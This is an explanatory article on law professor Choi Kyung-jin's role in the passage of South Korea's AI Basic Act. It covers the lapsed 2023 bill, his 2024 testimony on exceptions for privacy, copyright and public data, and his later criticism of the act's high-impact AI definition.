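# Choi Kyung-jin and the passage of South Korea's AI Basic Act

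## Who Choi Kyung-jin is, and why South Korea had no AI law before 2024

South Korea's AI Basic Act is the country's general law on artificial intelligence. Its full English title is the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust. The National Assembly, South Korea's parliament, passed it on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Choi Kyung-jin (최경진, also written Kyoungjin Choi) is a law professor at Gachon University. He spoke in favour of such a law while the Assembly was considering it, then criticised part of the Act and helped lead work on amending it.

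### Choi's career and offices

Choi worked on electronic commerce and privacy before he turned to AI. In 1998 he published a book on electronic commerce law. It was the first professional work on the subject in Korea, according to *Kyoungjin Choi*, his profile on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). He has a doctorate from Sungkyunkwan University, a master's degree from Duke's law school and a licence to practise in New York. He also directs a research centre on AI and data policy at Gachon.

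Choi's most relevant post for AI law was an earlier one in privacy, as chair of the committee behind the 2023 revision of the Personal Information Protection Act, South Korea's general privacy statute. His OECD profile calls it the "Drafting Committee", but the Korean name in the author's note to his newspaper column translates as a study committee for the revision, which is probably the safer description. The same note credits Choi himself with designing the privacy rules of the data era, though author's notes tend to be generous. The work put him close to a question that matters greatly to AI developers, which is when they may train a system on personal data. He asked for exceptions on this point when he testified to the Assembly in September 2024.

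Choi belongs to the OECD's expert group on AI, data and privacy, and has represented South Korea at the United Nations commission on international trade law. He also leads the Korean Association for AI and Law (KAAIL), an academic society. He already led it in May 2023, when he gave the welcome remarks at a conference on generative AI, according to the programme of KLRI and KAAIL's *Legal policy challenges and countermeasures in the era of generative AI* (2023). The association re-elected him for a term from 23 December 2024 to 22 December 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korean Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law Elects Professor Choi Kyung-jin*. That term began three days before the Assembly passed the act.

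Choi's opinions as president are not necessarily the association's. Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University who chaired a subcommittee in the association's later amendment project, told the science ministry in 2021 not to copy the European approach. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, also mentions that the association's members struggled to agree on what to propose.

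Choi (2026) sets out his general view of technology law most plainly in a September column, *기술 대혁신 시대, 법은 무엇을 '패치'해야 하나*. He grants that a law passed before a technology has developed can restrict harmless innovation, but he thinks legislators can lay a minimal foundation early, much as engineers design for earthquakes in advance. He also rejects the choice between "regulation" and "promotion" as outdated. In the same month he introduced a textbook that he had edited with 34 contributors. He calls the AI Basic Act a response to the demands of the time in the text he wrote to introduce it, which Bang Eun-ju (2026) printed in *인공지능의 법과 정책...각계 전문가 34명 저술*. He wrote both pieces about eight months after the act took effect, so they are weak evidence of what he thought while the first bills were pending.

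### What a framework act is

A framework act (기본법, also translated as "basic act") is a Korean statute that sets principles, institutions and general duties for a field. It leaves the details to government decrees and sector-specific laws. Yang Seung-yeop (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, describes a basic act on AI as a rough outline of the direction for industrial development and regulation.

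An older example of a framework act is the Framework Act on Intelligence Informatization, which covers technology that electronically learns, reasons and makes decisions. This includes AI, though the act doesn't name it. The act requires public agencies to promote the use of such technology, and service providers to "endeavor" to improve access for disabled and elderly people. Article 60 allows the science minister to set minimum safety measures, including a way to shut a system down in an emergency. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea*, found no sign that the minister had announced any, so one of the act's more important provisions appears to have gone unused while the act was in force.

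The AI Basic Act has much the same structure. The English article headings from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2026) list 43 numbered articles in six chapters. They cover basic principles, the act's relationship to other statutes, a national AI plan, a presidential council and a safety institute. The longest chapter concerns support for industry, from training data and data centres to start-ups. Most of the duties on companies are in Articles 31 to 36, which deal with telling users about AI, the safety of very large models, the domestic agents that some foreign companies must appoint, and high-impact AI. High-impact AI is the act's category for uses that may seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

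The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is more detailed. It bans certain practices outright and gives each type of company in the supply chain its own duties. Choi compared the two laws early in 2025 in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. The Korean act defines its duties broadly, without dividing them by type of company. Fines under the European act can reach 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Korean fines are capped at 30 million won, or roughly 20,000 US dollars, and can be imposed only for failing to notify users, failing to appoint a domestic agent, or disobeying a ministerial order to stop or correct a violation.

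Choi added that the real level of regulation could still change with the decrees. Any framework act is hard to judge on the day it passes, mainly because lawmakers have voted on an outline and officials will write much of what companies have to follow. Andrews, in *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation on the map*, likewise found that observers considered the law less prescriptive than the European one, with much left to later decrees.

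The AI Basic Act imposes binding duties and fines rather than only stating principles. ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, credits South Korea in *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) with being the first country to combine strategy, promotion and regulation in a single AI law. ITIF liked the combination but criticized the regulatory part as blunt.

According to Park, the science ministry combined support for industry and duties on industry in one bill for political reasons, because this gave it something to offer each camp. Officials hinted to him that they mainly wanted a legal basis for the support and included the duties to win over activist groups and progressive lawmakers. He also suspects the ministry wanted to extend its authority into AI before rival agencies did. Park took part in some of these events and had argued against the ministry's choice, so his reading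 of its motives deserves some caution. His claim that the bill was a political compromise is easier to accept, because the ministry itself described its approach as a balance between promotion and regulation.

### The bills that lapsed in May 2024

Before 2024, South Korea had rules that affected AI but no statute on AI as such. Under the Personal Information Protection Act, people can refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights, or demand an explanation of it. The General Act on Public Administration lets agencies leave a decision to a fully automated system if the decision involves no discretion. In mid-2024, a regulatory tracker on the legal site JD Supra still listed no Korean law that directly regulated AI.

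The government had wanted an AI law since December 2019, when its National AI Strategy called for a basic legal framework within a year. The science ministry gave the drafting to one of its agencies and convened a task force of lawyers and scholars four times between 2020 and 2023. AI bills began to appear in the 21st National Assembly (30 May 2020 to 29 May 2024). Park counts eleven, while The Legal 500's *South Korea* lists nine, presumably because the two define "AI bill" differently. On 14 February 2023 a subcommittee of the Assembly's science committee approved a merged text that drew on seven bills, according to The Legal 500's *TMT*, and had the ministry's backing.

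The merged bill provided for government support of the AI industry, a legal basis for ethical principles, and measures to make "high-risk" AI reliable. It also contained the principle of "allow first, regulate later", which soon drew more attention than the rest of the bill. Companies could develop and release AI by default, and the state would restrict it afterwards if problems appeared. This principle came directly from the 2019 strategy.

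Civic groups attacked the bill within weeks, demanding at a press conference in March 2023 that the science committee restart its review. Chang and colleagues, who come from digital rights groups and a teachers' union, cite the subcommittee's minutes in their complaint that it passed an entirely new kind of law with hardly any debate on the main issues. In August 2023 the National Human Rights Commission, a state body, recommended that the Assembly delete the "allow first" principle and add human rights impact assessments. The commission had been making a similar point for years. Park Cheol-eung's *Human Rights Commission Urges Inclusion of Human Rights Protection in AI Legislation* reported its request for rights safeguards in an earlier bill to promote the AI industry.

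The ministry eventually agreed to drop the clause, though accounts differ on when. Chang and colleagues say it dropped the principle before the 21st Assembly ended, whereas Park places the removal in the 22nd Assembly's review. Both can be right, since the ministry seems to have offered to delete the clause while the old bill was still pending, and the Assembly settled the matter only when it reviewed the new bills.

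The offer did not save the bill. By then the civic groups wanted the Assembly to discard the whole text and start again, because the ministry had removed the clause without adding the duties on companies that the groups had asked for. The bill, which centred on promoting AI, also looked thin after President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety and the EU reached agreement on its AI Act in late 2023. The ministry pressed for passage in time for the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and then science minister Lee Jong-ho warned that the chance to pass the bill would be lost if the Assembly did not act that month. The bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended on 29 May.

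Park, who worries about too much regulation, and Chang and colleagues, who want more of it, both put the fight over that one clause near the centre of their explanations for this failure. So does The Asia Business Daily's *Kwon Chil-seung, Democratic Party Lawmaker Who Proposed the 'AI Basic Act'*. Since writers with such different sympathies agree, the explanation is probably sound, though perhaps incomplete. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer whom Andrews interviewed, plausibly adds worries about generative AI and deepfakes. However, Shin & Kim's *인공지능 관련 주요 법안 발의현황 및 정책 동향* (2023) dates the filing of one main bill to 7 December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its drafters are very unlikely to have been thinking much about chatbots.

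Another cause was the science committee's responsibility for broadcasting, one of the most bitterly partisan subjects in Korean politics. Park argues that fights over broadcasters regularly crowd out technical bills. He reports that in the next Assembly, eleven of the committee's twenty members were former journalists and three had a background in science or IT. Those figures illustrate a standing problem but cannot show that it sank this bill.

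Companies were unhappy that the bill lapsed. In *AI Basic Act and Dangun Law Repeal Bills Also Fail*, The Asia Business Daily cited an industry source who said that rules which arrived late and forced services to close could threaten a firm's survival. This concern is a little odd, given that the bill's best-known principle was to regulate later, but it explains why firms might prefer a law with some duties to no law at all.

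No statement by Choi on the merged bill has come to light, although he led the AI law association while the bill was pending and may well have commented on it. His documented arguments for a framework law begin in the next Assembly. His later support for the act doesn't show that he supported "allow first, regulate later".

### The second attempt

The 22nd National Assembly opened on 30 May 2024, and lawmakers began filing AI bills almost at once. Of the seven lawmakers who had proposed the lapsed bill, only Min Hyung-bae of the Democratic Party was re-elected. But the number of bills grew quickly, from six in August to ten by the committee's hearing in September and eleven by late October. The science committee eventually merged nineteen bills. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) sorts them into five from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two joint bills.

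The ruling People Power Party, the conservative party of President Yoon Suk Yeol, put promoting AI first. Jung Jeom-sik introduced its main bill, which every member of the party signed and which was in effect the government's proposal. The bill left out "allow first, regulate later" but otherwise stayed close to the merged bill of 2023. The Democratic Party, then in opposition, put safety first. According to The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly*, its bills stressed trustworthiness, ethical principles and management systems, while the ruling party's stressed industrial development and technical support.

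These labels exaggerate the distance between the parties. The Asia Business Daily's *Laying the Foundation for the Advancement of South Korea's AI Industry* describes a Democratic Party bill that offered support for AI businesses, industrial clusters and demonstration projects, alongside provisions on removing risks. Chang and colleagues, who would have welcomed a real advocate of strict rules, saw a series of similar bills and concluded that the government, ruling party and opposition all wanted more support for the industry. The parties disagreed more with civic groups than with each other, which helps explain how a bill that had stalled for more than a year in one Assembly could pass the next within seven months, by 260 votes out of 264.

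Most of the main dates below, up to the act's passage, come from Park. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* also gives the dates of promulgation and entry into force.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 29 May 2024 | The 21st National Assembly ends and its AI bills lapse |
| 30 May 2024 | The 22nd National Assembly opens |
| 24 September 2024 | The science committee holds a public hearing, with Choi among the experts |
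| 26 November 2024 | The science committee merges nineteen bills into one |
| 17 December 2024 | The Legislation and Judiciary Committee approves the merged bill |
| 26 December 2024 | The full Assembly passes the AI Basic Act |
| 21 January 2025 | The government promulgates the act |
| 17 September 2025 | The science ministry publishes a draft of the enforcement decree, the regulation that fills in the act's details |
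| 20 January 2026 | The government promulgates an amendment to the act |
| 21 January 2026 | The government issues the enforcement decree |
| 22 January 2026 | The act takes effect, with a grace period for fines |

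## What Choi argued before the law passed, up to December 2024

Choi's first documented argument for an AI law dates from 24 September 2024, when the science committee held the 22nd Assembly's first public hearing on AI bills. He testified alongside a corporate researcher, a lawyer and a civic campaigner. Two press reports cover his testimony, one in The Korea Times and the other in Asia Economy, *Special Measures Needed Such as Personal Data Regulation Sandbox* (Asia Economy publishes in English as The Asia Business Daily). A subheading in the second dates the hearing to April, before the 22nd Assembly had opened.

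### Common principles, with rules for each sector

According to The Korea Times, Choi recommended that the law set only the most fundamental principles that apply in every sector, and that each field have its own specific rules. The case for this design is that an AI that reads X-rays and one that scores loan applicants can both do serious harm, but the harms differ, and so do the regulators who understand them. Many other participants also wanted a law with only essential provisions.

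A short law is also easier to pass quickly. Detailed rules on medicine or copyright involve the health or culture ministry, and each ministry can delay a bill, whereas few people have a reason to object to a general principle. This link is an inference from how governments make laws, and Choi does not make it in either press report. An industry official made a similar point that December in Asia Economy's *Only the National Assembly Plenary Session Remains for the 'AI Basic Act'*, saying that the bill caused little disagreement because it had only basic content.

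Choi is on record as supporting a lean law. Other people argued that South Korea had to hurry. Choi is not known to have called for a fast vote, though the committee's minutes may show that he did.

The Assembly followed his design only in part. He wanted rules tailored to each area, but the act applies one set of duties to high-impact AI in fields as different as health care and hiring. The government was still planning the link to sector laws almost two years after the vote. On 6 November 2026 Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the presidential AI strategy committee, said that the government would set a direction for ministries to follow when writing or amending their own laws, with the AI Basic Act at the centre, according to Electronic Times' *하정우 부위원장 "AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화"* (2026).

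### The three special exceptions

Choi also asked for special exceptions (특례), provisions that lift or relax another law for a stated purpose, in three areas: privacy, copyright and public data. Asia Economy does not specify whether he wanted them in the AI law or in separate statutes. Including them in the AI law would have worked against his first recommendation, because different agencies handle the three areas and a bill that settled them all would have been long and probably slow to pass.

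The first exception was a sandbox for personal data. A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product for a limited time while the state suspends particular rules. Choi complained that the existing scheme mainly relaxed market-entry rules, such as permits, but not laws that prohibit certain acts. A robot maker, for example, might get permission to run its robots on the pavement but still have no right to train them on footage of the people they film. Choi wanted developers to be allowed to use the original personal data, or at least to train on it in a secure environment, within limits that fit the Personal Information Protection Act.

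The original data matters because pseudonymising or anonymising it removes information. A company that had lawfully collected personal data could use it for a new purpose only if it had separate consent or another legal basis, or if it first pseudonymised or anonymised the data. A self-driving system has to learn from people's posture and small movements, which is hard with data in that form, as Bang Eun-ju (2026) explains in *"AI용 데이터 쉽게 활용"...특례 신설 개보위법 개정안 국회 통과*.

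On 20 August 2026 the Assembly passed an amendment to the privacy act that comes close to what Choi had asked for. It lets developers use lawfully collected personal data to build AI if pseudonymised or anonymised data won't do and the project meets a public or social need. They must also take stronger safety measures and get approval from the Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator. The commission has 30 days to decide on a new kind of application and 15 days if it has already ruled on a similar one. If the risk to people is high, for instance because the data is sensitive, the applicant must assess it beforehand. The amendment takes effect on 9 March 2027, according to Segye Ilbo's *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정* (2026). A draft decree from November 2026 would also make developers appoint a responsible person and destroy the data once they no longer need it.

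This lasts longer than a sandbox exemption, which ran for two years by default and four at most. But a developer has to show a public or social need each time, which may be difficult for a company training a general chatbot. Choi's description of the old scheme was a little too harsh, at least by 2026, since regulators had used it to allow raw video for delivery robots and raw voice data to combat phone scams.

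Kwon Eun-gu, a patent attorney, sees the amendment as turning sandbox experiments into a general rule. Kwon (2026), in *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야*, also points out that the patients, pedestrians and callers whose data companies use in the experiments never applied to take part, a problem that carries over to the rule. One trial approved in May 2026 collects video of emergency patients, many of them unconscious, who are asked for consent afterwards.

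There is no evidence that Choi's testimony led to the amendment. The commission cited persistent demand from developers, and lawmakers filed the two underlying bills in January and March 2025. Choi's view seems to have stayed the same. In his September 2026 column, he wrote that control based on consent alone is hardly adequate for modern data flows, and he rejected the idea that protecting data more must mean using it less.

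The second exception concerned copyrighted works. Normally a developer needs the author's permission, and the author can refuse or name a price. Choi wanted developers to be able to collect works and train on them without consent, then pay through a "low-cost yet reasonable" compensation system. His reason is unclear in the English translation, but he seems to have meant that developers often can't tell whose work they are using. His scheme would spare them a huge number of negotiations, but authors would lose the right to refuse, and it is hard to see how anyone could pay them correctly without a record of which works were used.

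In June 2026 the government was instead planning standard contracts for trade in copyrighted works and support for insurance against copyright claims over AI, as Park Jin-hyuk (2026) reported in *'AI가 저작권 침해하면 어쩌지'…AI 정책보험 나온다*. By November the culture ministry was preparing a standard contract for AI training and hoped to issue it by the end of the year, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 학습용 저작물 이용 기준 마련* (2026). A contract needs the author's agreement, and insurance is useful only if the developer can still be liable. Neither measure rules out a statutory exception, but both suit a system in which developers still ask permission before using a work.

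The third exception was for public data. Choi said that public bodies hold a lot of meaningful data and keep some of it closed because it contains personal information. He proposed that a company apply for a licence and undergo an evaluation. A company that passed would take over the basic responsibility for the data and answer for any personal information its service later exposed or generated. This could change officials' incentives, since an official who releases data today risks being blamed for a leak and gains little from the release. But the company would be held liable only after the harm was done, and a small firm may be unable to pay for a large leak.

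The AI Basic Act did not create such a licence. Article 15 directs the government to pursue policies on training data, as Shin & Kim note, but it gives no company a right to any particular dataset. In June 2026 the Democratic Party lawmaker Lee Hoon-ki filed a bill that would amend the act to let developers use training data other than personal data. The bill was still pending in August (An Se-jun, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). It would not do much for Choi's purpose, since the records he had in mind stay closed because they contain personal data.

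### The other witnesses

Bae Kyung-hoon, then head of LG AI Research and science minister from 2025, held the view closest to Choi's. He suggested a minimal set of standards that lawmakers could refine as public discussion continued. He wanted regulation to address misuse rather than the technology itself, and said that companies could not neglect voluntary efforts because their survival depends on customers' trust. LG, for example, had a "red team" that looked for weaknesses in its models. The argument about trust works best when the person at risk is also the customer. A job applicant whom an employer's software rejects is not a customer who can switch to another company, so Bae's argument is weakest for many of the uses that the act later called high-impact.

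Ko Hwan-gyeong, a lawyer, cared more about definitions. He asked the committee to make the law interoperable with foreign rules and to examine its definitions of "AI" and "AI system" to keep its scope from growing too wide. He pointed to the definitions in the EU's AI Act and the American executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order four months later, which shows one risk of basing a statute on foreign models. Ko's concern about scope has held up better. In September 2025, ITIF listed an excessively broad definition of AI among the act's main faults.

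The hardest objections for Choi came from Yoo Seung-ik, a research professor at Handong University and deputy director of the civic group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. Yoo said the bills contained too little regulation and needed to specify who had to comply, what those companies had to do, and where people harmed by AI could complain. He also cited the National Human Rights Commission's call for an independent supervisor and said the newly launched National AI Committee was no substitute.

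Choi's design leaves a gap because, if the general law contains only principles, people have no specific protection until somebody writes the rules for their sector. South Korea's record on this is not encouraging, since the science minister apparently never used the power to set minimum safety measures under the older informatization act. Choi could reply that a general law with detailed duties would fit most sectors badly. That is a fair reply about duties, but it doesn't address Yoo's points about complaints and supervision, which a framework act could settle for every sector.

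The final text met some of Yoo's demands. It separates companies that develop AI from companies that use AI in their products, and gives them partly different duties. Under Article 40, the science ministry can investigate after a report or a complaint. But Yoo did not get an independent supervisor, because the ministry that promotes the industry also enforces the rules. Companies that use high-impact AI need only "endeavor" to assess its effect on basic rights.

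### The push for a quick vote

Kyung Na Kyung, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, made one of the fuller arguments for passing the law quickly about a month after the hearing. In Asia Economy's *Korea's National Competitiveness Without an AI Basic Act*, she wrote that the lack of a law hindered innovation because companies did not know what framework they would have to work within. She thought the Assembly should settle the basic framework first and refine the specific rules as the industry grew, since AI develops faster than earlier technologies. She warned that a delay caused by audits and party conflict would soon reduce the country's competitiveness.

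Her premise about uncertainty is plausible, and The Korea Times reported that companies were struggling while ministries pursued separate AI policies. Her foreign examples are less convincing. She praised Singapore for its long-term funding and state-backed research institution, which are reasons to spend money rather than to pass a general AI law. She said Japan was still studying how its industries used AI. She also said Europe had passed its law "swiftly", but the European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, more than three years before it came into force.

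Kim Dong-hwan, chief executive of the AI start-up FortyTwoMaru, told Asia Economy that it was right to pass the act quickly and then begin detailed discussion of training rights, copyright and portrait rights. These subjects overlap with those of Choi's exceptions, but Kim wanted to discuss them after the vote.

Civic groups asked for closer review during the same weeks. Four of them, including Yoo's, had criticised the ruling party's main bill in July. On 31 October they sent a second written opinion, *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024), with detailed positions on the eleven bills then pending. The committee had a merged text less than four weeks later.

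Lawmakers also faced no deadline like the one the earlier bills had missed. The 22nd Assembly sits until May 2028, so they could have spent another year on the text without losing it. Supporters of a quick vote had to argue that delay itself was harmful, and they offered little evidence of how much harm it did.

### From nineteen bills to one

At the September hearing the science committee's chair, Choi Min-hee (a Democratic Party lawmaker, not the professor), urged members to combine the bills. On 26 November the committee replaced all nineteen with its own text, called an "alternative". Kyoungsic Min told Andrews that most of the open disagreement was about which body should enforce the law and how far regulation should go.

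The bill then went to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which reviews bills before the final vote. The committee met on 17 December, two weeks after President Yoon declared martial law. Members agreed that the act should pass promptly, but Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* describes three disputes over its contents.

Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party objected to the exemption for defence and national security because the government would define its limits by decree. He asked whether the state could use exempt AI to track lawmakers, which he said had just happened during the martial law crisis. Science minister Yoo Sang-im answered that defence could have its own law later if necessary. This was a weak answer to a question about government abuse, since the government would decide the exemption's limits in the meantime.

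Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party attacked the ministry's power to investigate companies. He said this clause was missing from the original bills and added in the merged text. If he was right, the clause had not had a public hearing, which supports the later charge that lawmakers rushed the act.

The last dispute was about copyright. Jeong Hyang-mi, a culture ministry director, wanted developers of generative AI to disclose a list of their training data. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party called this unacceptable and unnecessary, since the act already deferred to special provisions in other laws. Minister Yoo said that Han Duck-soo, the prime minister and acting president, had settled the matter that morning, and that the director had gone outside the proper hierarchy. The Assembly left the requirement out of the act. The list would have provided at least part of the record that Choi's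 system of later payment seems to need, so omitting it made his copyright proposal harder to carry out.

On 26 December the full Assembly passed the act with 260 of 264 votes. Min also said that every party supported it and that there was no controversial debate. The vote supports his first claim, but there were controversies, and the minister had dealt with them mostly by promising later laws.

### Enacting first and amending later

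A senior science ministry official defended this approach in March 2025. The official told Asia Economy, in *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"*, that the ministry had decided to enact the law first and supplement it later with amendments or decrees because AI was growing so rapidly.

The ministry did gain something from the act. Announcing the vote, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) cited the act's support for industry, and the National AI Committee and the AI Safety Institute, which the act gave a legal basis. But the committee had been working since September, so part of the gain was formal. Companies also got about a year's notice of their main duties, and Minister Yoo said the act would help resolve "corporate uncertainty".

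It settled whether there would be a law, but what the law required was much less clear, because the act left the exact scope of high-impact AI and the detailed compliance standards to the decree. The act also left open how large an AI model had to be before the safety duties applied, and how large a foreign company had to be before it needed a domestic agent. Article 33 required companies to check in advance whether their AI was high-impact, with the option of asking the minister. A company could therefore know all the duties in the act without knowing whether they applied to it. Within three months companies were complaining that they could not develop AI to such vague standards, and the ministry official acknowledged that "high-impact" needed a clearer definition.

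The ministry's reasoning was stronger for some gaps than for others. A decree can set a threshold or explain a category, and officials may well do this better after a year of consultation than lawmakers could in December. But changing the act's definition of AI, creating an independent supervisor or removing the power to investigate requires another vote, and by then ministries and companies have an interest in keeping what already exists. ITIF called for the Assembly to make structural amendments. In January 2026, ten days before the act took effect, Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described growing support for debating amendments from the act's first day, because lawmakers had written it before they fully understood how each industry would use AI.

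Choi preferred sector rules, which would have given some protection against that mistake by keeping the general law away from questions that lawmakers couldn't yet answer. The Assembly used a framework law to move quickly, but included cross-sector duties that it had not finished defining. By the end of February 2025 the AI law association had 65 experts studying amendments, and Choi chaired the general subcommittee.

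## Choi's criticism of the high-impact AI rules, from 2025

Choi had asked for the AI Basic Act, which places its heaviest duties on high-impact AI. His best-documented criticism of the act is that companies cannot tell which systems fall into that category.

### Which AI counts as high-impact

Article 2 sets two conditions. The AI system must be one that may significantly affect human life, physical safety or basic rights, or pose a risk to them, and somebody must be using it in a listed area. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives ten areas:

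- energy supply
- production of drinking water
- provision of health care
- medical devices, including digital ones
- nuclear materials and facilities
- analysis of biometric data for criminal investigations or arrests
- judgments or evaluations that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan screening
- the main operations of vehicles and transport systems
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checking who qualifies for a service
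- assessment of pupils from early childhood to secondary school

The government can add further areas by decree.

The rules apply regardless of a company's industry. As the lawyer Lee Keun-woo (2026) explains in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, a car parts maker falls under the hiring area if it uses AI to select applicants. Lee also thinks the words "such as" could extend the rules to staff appraisals, promotions and insurance underwriting.

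Under the science ministry's guideline, an AI system meets the definition only if its use falls in a listed area and its impact or risk is significant. According to Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), a law firm's summary of an early version, significance depends on how essential the threatened rights are and how far the AI heightens the risk to them. Companies should also consider the system's purpose and context, including its positive effects and social acceptability. In a later account, Lee Keun-woo adds how often harm may occur, what happens if the system malfunctions, and how much a person really intervenes.

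### What a company has to do

The company first judges for itself whether its AI is high-impact, in the advance review that Article 33 requires. If it asks the science minister to confirm that judgment, it must attach an outline of the product and the training data. The ministry wants such requests only from companies that have already done their own review. The reply can take a long time, so Lee Keun-woo advises companies to allow for it in their launch schedules. The ministry's support desk gives free advice but no rulings. A company that decides its AI is not high-impact should keep its reasons in writing, because otherwise it cannot prove it carried out the review.

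If the AI is high-impact, Article 34 applies. The ministry's guideline for operators, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, divides the article's duties into five:

- a plan for managing risks
- a way to explain the AI's final result, the main criteria behind it and the training data, as far as this is technically possible
- a plan for protecting users
- human management and supervision
- documents that show what the company has done

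Under Article 31, the company must also tell users in advance that the service uses high-impact AI. It is fined for violating Article 34 only if it then disobeys an order to correct the violation.

Article 35, on impact assessment, is softer still, since companies need only make an effort to carry one out. But public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed, according to the text of the article in the ministry's *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* (2026). Companies that sell to schools or welfare offices therefore have a much stronger commercial reason to do an assessment than companies that sell hiring software to private employers.

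### Two tools for one job opening

Lee Keun-woo uses two AI hiring tools to explain the test. One corrects typing errors in job applications, and the other scores and ranks the applicants.

Lee places both tools in the hiring area, so they have to be separated at step two. One could also argue that a tool for typing errors makes no "judgment or evaluation" and fails at step one. The outcome is the same either way, because the tool helps a person who still has to choose, and its mistakes will rarely lose anyone a job. But if the recruiter simply invites the ranking tool's top 20, the ranking has eliminated 480 people, and possibly nobody has read their applications.

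Step two considers how much a person really intervenes, and a manager's signature on the final list is weak evidence of that. Lee Keun-woo doubts that a manager's sign-off is enough to make the impact insignificant if the manager copies the AI's ranking. A system that gives the manager only an approval button could even hurt the employer, because it leaves a record that the review was a formality. The employer would have a better case if the manager read applications from below the cut-off, had the authority to change the order, and sometimes changed it.

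### Choi's objection

Choi criticized "the uncertainty of concepts like high-impact or 'significant impact'" at a science committee hearing on 25 February 2025, two months after the act passed, according to Asia Economy's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. The research institute of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, an industry body, had already complained on 31 December 2024 that the definition of high-impact AI came with no specific standards, so companies would struggle to apply it early in a technology's development, according to Asia Economy's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*.

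The industry body's chairman, Park Sung-ho, testified beside Choi but had a slightly different worry, that even detailed decrees and official interpretations would leave companies unable to respond quickly when the technology changed. Park, not Choi, asked at the same hearing to delay the regulatory provisions by two to three years.

The wording of Article 2 supports Choi. "Significant impact" appears in the general definition and again in the listed area that covers hiring and loans. A water company knows that it produces drinking water, so it only has to interpret the phrase once, under the general definition. An employer has to interpret it twice, first to find out whether it is in a listed area and then under the general definition. The uncertainty is therefore greatest in the clause that can apply to almost any company with employees.

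Choi was more specific in January 2026. He told Financial News that unclear regulation is worse than strict regulation and gave the definition in Article 2 as the prime example, because it conflates "high impact" with "high risk". The newspaper quotes no illustration from him, but it is easy to supply one. A loan-scoring system that is almost never wrong still has a large impact on every applicant. A control system in a water plant may affect nobody for years and yet carry a small risk of disaster. The act covers both with a single "or", although they seem to call for different precautions. The ministry's test blurs the difference further by letting positive effects count in the assessment, which makes more sense for a test of risk than for one of impact. (CSET's translation drops the words about risk, so the problem is invisible there. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework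 Act* translates both halves.)

Choi's comparison of unclear rules to strict regulation is probably too strong for this act. The fines are low and the government has promised a grace period before it imposes any, so a company that guesses wrong in good faith risks little at first. A strict rule could cost a small company more. Unclear rules also lead to other problems, mainly legal fees and postponed launches, but nobody has measured them here.

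In an early 2025 analysis for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Choi wrote that decrees and guidelines for each sector would define the types and scope of high-impact AI before the act took effect. This fitted his 2024 preference for sector-specific rules. By January 2026, when the draft decree had been public for almost four months, he was asking for a clearer definition in the act itself. He seems to have lost some confidence in decrees and guidelines, or at least to have concluded that they could not fix the act's wording.

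### The amendment committee

The AI law association set up its AI Basic Act Amendment Research Committee, a group of 65 experts, on the day of the February hearing. Asia Economy listed the tasks of the committee's five subcommittees as the act's scope and obligations, a "rationalization" of investigations and sanctions, and special provisions to support innovation. The list does not include complaints and compensation for people harmed by AI, which civic groups had asked for. The AI industry hoped the work would lead to fewer rules and more support.

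The science ministry was fairly welcoming, though it promised to listen to companies and civic groups as well. The committee could therefore seek influence through the ministry's decree and guidelines or through a change in the law.

Financial News reported in January 2026 that the association had submitted proposed amendments to the National Assembly. The text of those proposals has not been found, so it is unclear whether they contained a new definition of high-impact AI or how they would have changed companies' duties. Choi's remarks that month are the best clue to what he wanted, but they may not match what 65 people agreed to submit.

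There is little sign that the Assembly adopted any of it. When it amended the act at the end of December 2025, it renamed and enlarged the national AI committee, defined "training data" and gave AI research institutes a legal basis, according to DLA Piper. Other amendments, in force since 21 July 2026, promote AI use by public bodies. The accompanying decree added job seekers and employees of small companies outside the capital region to the groups that policymakers must consult because they have trouble using AI, according to Shin & Kim's note on the draft. The three articles that the KLRI lists as additions (17-2, 22-2 and 22-3) are all in the chapter on supporting the industry.

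Choi was still criticising the definition in January 2026, after that vote, and lawyers were quoting the same wording in August, so his main request had not succeeded by then. The association may have influenced the ministry's guidelines, which are more detailed than the act, but no public record connects the guidelines to its work.

### Whether decrees and guidelines are enough

The ministry's plan to enact the law first and supplement it later has some merit for high-impact AI, because Article 2 already names the areas and officials only have to explain them. The ministry released its guideline on the day the act took effect and adopted a revised version a week later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026).

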